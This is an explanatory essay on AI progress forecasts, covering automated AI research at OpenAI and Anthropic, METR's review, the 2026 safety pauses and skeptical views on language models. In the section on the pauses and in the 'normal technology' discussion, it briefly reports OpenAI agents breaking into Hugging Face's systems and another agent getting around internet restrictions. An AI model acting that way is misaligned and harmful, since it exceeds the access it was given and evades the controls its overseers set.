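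### Estimates of r

In a 2025 analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. That range covers every row of the table.

A second way to estimate r, the return to research, uses growth rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Effort is an average of researchers and compute, weighted by spending. In the estimates the paper collects, AI companies' staff grows two- to threefold a year, chips grow 3.3-fold, and researchers' pay makes up about a third of model development costs. If staff grows 2.5-fold and chips represent all other spending, research effort roughly triples each year.

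Published estimates of algorithmic progress then give very different values of r:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at frontier scale) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training, a newer estimate) | 2.1 |

These figures are rough, partly because companies don't publish how much computation they use to run AI for research. The two sides are arguing about a number that developers could measure, so better company data could settle much of this part of the disagreement.

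### Compute for experiments

The most serious objection to the simple model is that experiments need chips. A researcher with an idea for training a better model has to test it, and a million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people would use would spend much of their time waiting. Experiments already take most of the available computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

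To include this in the formula, suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips raises useful research effort by a factor of only about 1.41, the square root of two. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, that is 26% longer instead of 11% less. Progress speeds up only if r is above 2.

Aschenbrenner answered that automated researchers would use experiments better. They could test ideas on small models, think for the equivalent of months before each run, and write code with fewer bugs. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need. The square root in the example is only an illustration, and researchers have not established the true relationship. Cunningham and colleagues cite one inconclusive attempt to estimate it from changes in the relative cost of staff and compute.

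Cunningham and colleagues also describe how research could speed up and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the total would only halve. Some improvements are also limited in size. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI is likely to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with choosing a new architecture, where a proper test takes a lot. If so, progress would come in spurts.

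AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. A system could be superb at optimising training code and still lack the data to learn how a hospital or a building site operates. Its developer would see research speed up rapidly, but most other employers would see a tool that does some tasks well and others badly. *AI 2027* leaves little room for this outcome, because its scenario goes from superintelligent research to superiority at every task in a month.

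Growing revenue from better models could ease the chip shortage by paying for more chips. However, this feedback takes years because it depends on building factories and power supplies.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the return to research with the help that research gets from more capable models and the capability gained from better algorithms. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Judging by engineers' own reports, which could overstate the gains, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten index points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4. In September 2026, they therefore answered "not yet" to whether progress was sustaining its own acceleration, though they call the calculation rough and think the return has been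 rising.

### Company figures on automated research

Most of the direct evidence comes from companies measuring their own progress. In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

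OpenAI's researchers have changed how they work. Willison describes a company chart of the median researcher's daily spending on AI, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that researchers find the models useful, but discoveries may not have risen in proportion to spending.

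Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development its models do. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI at AL3 "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

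To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic was therefore using its own model to grade work done by its models. The rise since February is large enough that modest grading errors would not erase it, but the 26% figure is less reliable.

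Leading a quarter of the tasks also doesn't mean producing a quarter of the progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. It can fill many baskets at first, but people still have to pick the higher fruit. This comparison fits a METR experiment, reported by The Decoder, in which six AI models made only small gains when trying to speed up a training task that people had already optimised heavily.

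### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

In November, METR published the first detailed outside study and estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. The evaluators interviewed researchers and had access to internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results from unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible for the overall pace. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

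Lifland and colleagues convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). They calculate that this puts Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Earlier in the year they had judged that AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario, so this result accounts for most of their move to 2027.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who use its best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be overestimating, but this figure and the lower one could both be right. If AI makes slightly less than half of the work 12 times as fast, the whole job goes 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did that part instantly, the whole job would go only about 1.9 times as fast. On this reading, further acceleration depends on AI taking over work that people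 still do, such as reviewing code, which according to The Decoder had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by the summer.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. It also found that researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, although some evidence suggested that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

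Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. McCandlish gave commercial reasons and added that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers copy it. The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a single step up with Claude Mythos. The case for a continuing acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test.

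Anthropic has moved towards METR's view. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, and until the autumn the company maintained that it had seen no sustained doubling. METR disagreed about how clear this was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

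On 10 November Anthropic told American regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the declaration is partly a forecast of where the company's research will go, made by people with unusually good information.

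Even a confirmed doubling would not show that progress can sustain its own acceleration, because research could stay at twice its old speed. For the feedback to be self-sustaining, the pace would have to keep rising without more people, chips or spending on AI researchers. All of these have been growing, so they could account for much of the acceleration at Anthropic.

### Evidence from everyday research tasks

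The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have relied too heavily on benchmarks. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, on tasks messier than those in METR's collection. The length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. Naam expects the gap between forecasts and real work to keep widening.

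This is a strong reason to doubt the date for a superhuman AI researcher, which would have to do the messy work too. It is weaker evidence against METR's findings, because assistants can save their users a great deal of time without finishing long projects alone. Naam also used little or no Anthropic data, because the company had not released figures of the same quality, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have progressed at different rates. The figures would conflict directly only if Anthropic's models were failing at long, messy research tasks as often as OpenAI's while autonomous work was still speeding up Anthropic's research.

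A paper by 22 researchers, dated 28 September 2026, is more tentative than *AI 2027*. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, the paper includes extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That is close to OpenAI's target of March 2028. Such a system could still need people to decide which projects to run. Anthropic believes it is on a similar path, in which people keep control of direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more.

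### The pauses of 2026

The dates in *AI 2027* and its updates assume that companies develop AI about as fast as they can, but in 2026 companies sometimes chose to slow down. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

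So far these pauses have caused so little delay that a forecast ignoring them would have been wrong by only weeks. If capabilities double every four months, a six-week delay loses about a third of a doubling. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and METR's measurements at Anthropic include models that finished training between July and October, during the pauses.

Later pauses could affect automated research more than other uses of AI. A research agent has to run code and experiments, so a ban on tools stops its work even if employees can still ask the model questions. The incidents behind the pauses also came from agents acting with considerable independence, which automated research requires. Faster progress might therefore lead to more incidents and longer pauses, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the speed of progress and the chance of a slowdown as unrelated.

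Competition discourages companies from slowing down. Without an agreement, a company that stops risks losing its lead to one that continues. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

Pauses would have to be far longer than those of 2026 to delay the break beyond 2030. If a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise arrive in late 2027, a two-year halt would move it to late 2029. *AI 2027* puts superintelligence four months after that stage, so it would still arrive before the end of 2030. If that step took two years instead, superintelligence would arrive in late 2031.

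## The view that a new way of learning is needed

Most of the forecasts so far assume that language models can keep improving until they do the job of an office worker or a researcher. Several well-known researchers and commentators doubt this. They expect larger language models to stay much like today's, and think that a fundamentally new system would have to learn in a different way. They disagree about what is missing and about whether to replace language models or add to them.

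### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, begins his argument with how quickly people and animals learn. In a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. The teenager already knows how objects move, and so can predict what would happen if the car went off a cliff. A system that learned only by trial and error would have to fall off thousands of times to learn to avoid it.

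LeCun wants machines to acquire this background knowledge mainly by watching. His proposed system would work as follows:

1. It watches part of a video, predicts what comes next, and corrects itself when it sees what happened. Because any clip could continue in countless ways, it predicts an abstract summary of the next part instead of every pixel.
2. It learns how actions change things, so that it can predict the next situation from the present one and a proposed action. This is its "world model".
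3. It plans by running possible sequences of actions through the world model and scoring the predicted results against a goal.
4. It takes the first action in the best sequence, looks at the result and plans again.

Engineers have planned rocket trajectories in much this way since the 1960s, but they write the equations by hand. LeCun wants the machine to learn a model of everything else, including people. In 2022 nobody had got the first step to work well on video. One difficulty is that a network can learn to give every clip the same summary, which is easy to predict but useless. LeCun also did not know how a machine could learn to divide a long plan into smaller ones.

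He prefers prediction to other kinds of training because it provides more feedback. In reinforcement learning, the system occasionally receives a single number that measures how well it did. A label that assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 categories provides about 10 bits of information. A system that predicts video can compare its prediction with the entire next clip.

If the method worked, a robot could learn to drive in 20 hours, or to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher after one demonstration. LeCun gives both examples in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* and contrasts them with language models that can pass the bar exam.

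LeCun also makes an argument from the quantity of data, which Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* reproduces. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly a megabyte a second, so the child has taken in about 5.8 × 10^13 bytes, which LeCun rounds up to 10^14. He concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that there are 10^13 tokens of high-quality public text, or about 4 × 10^13 bytes, which is not much less than the child's total. Much of what the child sees is also repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next, so the argument has to rest on what vision contains that text lacks.

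### The object on the pushed table

LeCun gave an example of this missing content in the 2022 interview. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it.

Just over a year later, OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner used LeCun's prediction as an example of misplaced pessimism, because GPT-4 could easily reason about physical interactions of this kind. A correct answer to LeCun's exact question would prove little, since his interview had already put the answer in writing. A better test would change the situation, for example by using a ball, which might roll, a tall vase, which might topple, or a very sudden pull, which might leave the object behind.

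The prediction failed because LeCun assumed that text carries no information about a fact unless it explains that fact explicitly. People rarely write that objects move with the table under them, but they often write about spilled coffee, loaded trays and boxes on carts. A network can predict such sentences better if it represents which objects are resting on which, so it can learn the rule without seeing it stated.

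The example is strong evidence against LeCun's claim about what models can learn from text, but it hardly weakens his narrower claim that physical skill needs other kinds of data. To push a loaded table without spilling anything, a robot must judge friction and force many times a second, and describing the outcome in words doesn't test that ability. Developers can supply some of this other data without giving up language models, by training them on images and video.

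LeCun still holds this view. He left Meta to start AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, and in September 2026 he called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. In the 2022 interview he gave no date for success, but described learning world models as the big challenge of the next decade.

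### Learning from the agent's own experience

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to relying on human data. They argue that developers have used up most of the data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that human data can't include discoveries nobody has made yet. They add that human judges limit a system that learns from their ratings, because they won't reward a good strategy if they don't recognize its value.

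Their alternative is an agent that learns from the results of its own actions over months or years. A fitness agent, for example, might work like this:

1. The user sets a goal, such as getting fitter, and connects the agent to a device that records heart rate, sleep and steps.
2. A neural network combines these measurements into a reward, which is the number the agent tries to raise.
3. The agent predicts how the user will respond to different suggestions, and makes the one that looks best for the long term.
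4. It compares the prediction with what happens, corrects its model of the user, and carries on.
5. If the user is unhappy with the results, that feedback changes how the network calculates the reward.

A 2023 model could recommend an exercise plan, but it could not find out whether the plan had worked and use the result to improve the next one. Silver and Sutton expect agents that can do this to go beyond human knowledge, particularly in science, where they could run experiments and learn from the results. They also expect these agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language.

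Their best evidence comes from mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had built up over many years, and then generated 100 million more by trying to prove statements and having a computer check each attempt. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof got quick and reliable feedback. The fitness agent gets sleep data only once a night, and a bad result might be due to a noisy neighbour rather than the agent's advice. It could learn faster by pooling data from many users, but it would still have to wait weeks to see whether an exercise plan worked. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time and suggest that this may slow AI's self-improvement. They also acknowledge that earlier systems of this type mastered games with precise rewards but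 did not progress to open-ended problems.

They call the transition "imminent" but give no year. Silver has since acted on the idea. He left Google DeepMind in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company built around reinforcement learning.

LeCun and Silver both want agents that plan with a world model, but they disagree about how agents should acquire that model. In 2022 LeCun predicted that reinforcement learning and continual learning would become obsolete, useless or easy once machines could learn world models by prediction. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly by acting. If LeCun is right, an agent should learn most of what it needs before it starts to act, so a few hours of practice would be enough.

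### Learning on the job

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel came to his view by trying to use language models at work. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) describes how he spent more than 100 hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and they did not improve beyond that. His human editors, by contrast, had become very good by noticing small things about the audience and what he liked.

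He compares using a model to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries once and makes a mistake, so the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play without any practice. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

Karpathy made a similar complaint in October 2025 to Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks of an agent as an intern, and said that nobody would yet hire one, partly because it doesn't remember what people tell it. His proposed remedy resembles sleep:

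1. During the day, the model collects what happens in its context window, the text it can take in at once.
2. Afterwards, it reviews the day at length, works out what mattered and writes practice material for itself.
3. Training on this material changes the model's parameters, perhaps only a small set of them that belongs to one user.
4. The next day, it starts with an empty context window but keeps what it learned.

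Patel gives even odds that by 2028 AI will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and even odds that by 2032 it will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expects such a system to be far more than a good employee, because its copies could pool what they learned in every job. Karpathy estimates that agents that work like employees will take a decade, based on intuition from about 15 years in the field.

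Patel later put more weight on gradual progress. In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, but that reaching human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He therefore did not expect the first company that began solving the problem to gain a large lead over its rivals.

### Possible substitutes for lasting learning

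Developers might be able to work around this problem instead of solving it. The simplest workaround is a long context window, because models learn within a conversation. Patel found that the model began to make good suggestions after he had rewritten a few bad paragraphs of an essay, but he lost this progress when the session ended.

A calculation in Patel's interview with Karpathy helps explain why text in the context window is so useful. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters can hold only about 0.07 bits per training token. While running, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares what the model keeps from training to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and text in the context window to having the book open.

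Keeping everything in context would take a lot of memory, however. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or 30 million tokens at Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute. That is 30 times what Claude Fable 5.2 can take in. With Llama 3's memory use per token, storing them would take nearly 10 terabytes for a single worker. Newer designs can store much less per token, so the memory needed may fall a long way by 2030, but a model would also have to find the right detail among 30 million tokens.

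A cheaper option is for the AI to keep written notes. Some coding agents already summarise long sessions, but Patel found that Anthropic's Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. An agent that also kept the full record could look the reason up. This approach should work for knowledge that people can put into words, such as which client hates phone calls. It is less promising for a video editor's sense of timing, which, like playing the saxophone, is harder to put into words.

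The third substitute is frequent retraining. AI companies already pay for many practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this makes little sense if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

A third possibility is that training in advance covers most of what employers need. A company can teach a model Excel once and use the skill in every copy, whereas each human worker has to learn it separately. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, took roughly this view on Patel's podcast. He expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress on the underlying methods stopped, because data on those tasks are easy to collect. Patel thinks less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.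 Training in advance suits skills that many employers need, so which forecast is more accurate depends on how much of a typical job consists of knowledge found only in one firm.

Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include some of these workarounds. Their definition covers any adaptation to feedback, whether the system changes its parameters or only responds to what is in its context. An agent that keeps good notes could therefore meet their definition, but Karpathy wants agents to store what they learn in their parameters.

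Karpathy has changed his mind about a related question, how useful agents are for programming. In October 2025 he said that agents had helped little with an unusual programming project and were bad at writing code that nobody had written before, which was one reason he doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research. In January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself, with autocomplete, to leaving 80% to agents. His agents later ran the 700 experiments described above. Those experiments had a score that the agents could check, so they are weak evidence that an agent could learn an employee's job.

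### New skills and reliable abstraction

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks most AI tests measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. If two students get the same exam mark, one after 1,000 practice problems and the other after ten, Chollet would call the second more intelligent. By this standard, a developer who raises a model's score with more training data may have improved its skill without making it more intelligent.

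Chollet wants a system that writes a small program for each new problem, drawing on a library of reusable ideas such as symmetry or counting. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar task, a neural network would suggest which ideas to combine, and a search would test the combinations until one explained all the examples. The system would then add anything useful to its library. Such a system could learn the rules of a new game from a handful of moves, whereas a 2023 model usually needed something similar in its training data.

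Others share Chollet's concern but not his solution. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Karpathy thinks models rely too heavily on what they have memorised. He wants to remove that knowledge and keep only a "cognitive core" that can solve problems and look up facts.

In 2025 Chollet cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, after reasoning models began to adapt to new puzzles. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, published very high scores for GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's newest test but said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

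The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to make AI more reliable by combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A language model may answer a question correctly a thousand times and then fail when it is worded unusually. In his approach, a network would turn a description into statements such as "Ann is Bob's mother", and a separate program would apply rules to them. Once the program has the rule for grandmothers, it works for any names, including ones that never appeared in training.

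Marcus has made this case since the early GPT models. He recalls in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that LeCun dismissed his examples in 2019 as showing only weakness at mathematics. Marcus answered that the real problem was the lack of robust models of how events unfold over time, and LeCun now says something similar.

Later models no longer fail on many of those examples. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tested an advanced version of GPT-3 on questions that GPT-2 had got wrong, pairing each with a similar question in case OpenAI had added the known answers by hand. He used the results to argue that larger models would overcome such failures. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that OpenAI had fixed some of the examples but none of the general problems, which included physical and social reasoning and keeping track of objects.

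This reply is reasonable, because answering ten questions correctly doesn't show that a model will get the next thousand right. But it also makes the claim hard to test. People make mistakes in physical and social reasoning too, so Marcus needs to say how low a model's error rate must be for him to consider the problem solved.

Marcus has been more specific in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The bet lists ten tasks, including writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery, and Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage stands to lose $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, so Brundage needs to be at least 91% confident of winning to expect to make money. In September 2026 Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

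### Whether reasoning models are a new method

People on both sides count reasoning models as evidence for their view. Those who expect language models to keep improving see reasoning models as language models with an extra stage of training. Silver and Sutton see them as an early case of learning from experience, and cite DeepSeek's R1 alongside AlphaProof. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces both AlphaGo and reasoning models to reinforcement learning. Marcus has claimed that models that write and run code partly vindicate combining neural networks with symbols.

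Silver and Sutton's own description of the era of experience makes it possible to be more precise:

| Feature | Reasoning models such as R1 | Coding agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learns over a long stream of experience | No. Each attempt in training is separate, and learning stops at release | Within one task; later only through notes or retraining |
| Acts on its surroundings | Hardly. It writes an answer | Yes, but mainly in software |
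| Reward comes from results | Partly. A program checks the answer, but people chose most of the problems | Partly, as when code passes its tests |
| Thinks in its own way | Mostly no. It reasons in human language | Mostly no |

The biggest change is in the training data. R1 learned partly from its own attempts, including reasoning that no person had written. But this worked only because the model had already learned from people. Years before ChatGPT, Karpathy tried to train an agent at OpenAI to use web pages, but it pressed keys and clicked more or less at random and almost never earned a reward to learn from. A language model succeeds often enough for training to reinforce its successes. Even then, Karpathy considers the method crude. He calls it "sucking supervision through a straw" because it reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns.

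Reasoning models are therefore best described as a new training method added to an old kind of system. They are also the most recent example of how long a new method takes to arrive. The first ones came out 18 months after GPT-4. Patel takes this as a reason for pessimism, since training on problems with checkable answers sounds simple and still took a long time to get right. But even if another addition of this kind took twice as long, it could start in 2027 and be in use by 2030.

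It is less clear that lasting learning can be added in this way. Readers of Astral Codex Ten have debated the view that reinforcement learning can't turn an imitator into a continual learner, so developers would have to train a system to learn continually from the start. One reader thought the remaining obstacles were mostly practical and economic.

Replacing language models would take longer than adding to them, because a replacement would have to catch up with models that already earn billions of dollars, and it might need data and hardware that nobody has yet assembled. LeCun's convolutional networks, which now seem an obvious way to recognise images, had a similar problem in the mid-2000s, when they lost to hand-designed methods because the datasets were too small and the computers too slow. Karpathy expects the basic design to last, and guesses that the leading systems of 2035 will still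 be giant neural networks trained by making many small adjustments to their parameters. His sleeping intern could also be built this way.

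## The view that AI remains an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that what happens outside an AI system matters more than the internal changes that LeCun, Silver and Karpathy argue about. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed the economy enormously, but it took decades for people to build products around them and for organisations to learn to use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

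Although they call AI "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the industrial revolution. But when the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

### From invention to effect

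When Narayanan presented the essay at a World Bank conference, he divided the process into four stages. The table adds the main obstacles that he and Kapoor describe.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | A language model that can write code | Data, computing costs, unsolved research problems |
| Products | A code editor with the model built in | Making an unreliable model dependable enough for a particular job |
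| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | People need time to learn and to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each user | Reorganisation, regulation, and changes that need many parties to agree |

The switch from steam to electricity in factories shows why the last stage takes so long. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners who just replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the flow of work and retrained the staff.

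Faster AI research shortens only the first stage. Suppose, for illustration, that the four stages take 1, 2, 5 and 12 years. If research became ten times as fast, the total would fall from 20 years to 19.1. This assumes that better models don't shorten the later stages, which critics of the essay dispute.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may face higher barriers than electricity did, because the economy is already full of technology and rules. Earlier software has delivered many of the easy gains, and the work that remains is often slow for reasons that have little to do with technology. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century equipment, although its drawbacks are well known. In law, competition can cancel out the benefit of AI, because if both sides in a lawsuit can draft ten times as many documents, each also has ten times as many to answer.

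### Why they expect no threshold

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and it affected the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, and they find a flaw in each of the three usual ways of defining it:

- By its impact, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. This describes the world as much as the system. An AI can't replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run experiments on people, however capable it is.
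- By its internal workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers have no good way to observe this.
- By its behaviour on tests. Developers can train a system to pass the tests without making it useful.

"AI as Normal Technology" also distinguishes capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, from power, which is how much it can change its surroundings. Power depends on the permissions and tools that people provide, so a more capable system need not be more powerful. This distinction is useful, but it is weaker for a system that is good at hacking, because such a system can gain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

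"AI as Normal Technology" argues that "superintelligence" is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. This is partly because the paper doesn't treat human ability as biologically fixed. People think with tools, including AI, so better AI also raises the human standard that a superintelligence would have to beat. The paper accepts that computers far outperform people at chess, where a huge amount of calculation helps, but argues that few real tasks are like that. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people, equipped with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

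Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the limit comes from the events themselves, and that more computation adds little once a good team has used the available polls and data properly.

The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the study doesn't quite settle whether the prediction is wrong.

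### What the adoption figures show

OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment. They distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on how many people use the model, for how long and for what. Almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

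The use of reasoning later rose dramatically with GPT-5, which determined automatically when to reason. This supports the claim that products matter as well as models, but a single software release removed the barrier, which is less favourable to this view's timescale.

Adoption by American firms has been steady. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that, on one Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, or half a percentage point a month. If that pace continued, the share would reach about 49% in December 2030. An S-shaped curve through the same two points gives about 60%. Two points are weak evidence for either forecast, and the question doesn't distinguish a firm that uses AI for one small task from one that has reorganised around it.

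McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is roughly what we would expect from the factory example, although the share could stay flat even if profits from AI grew at firms that already had some.

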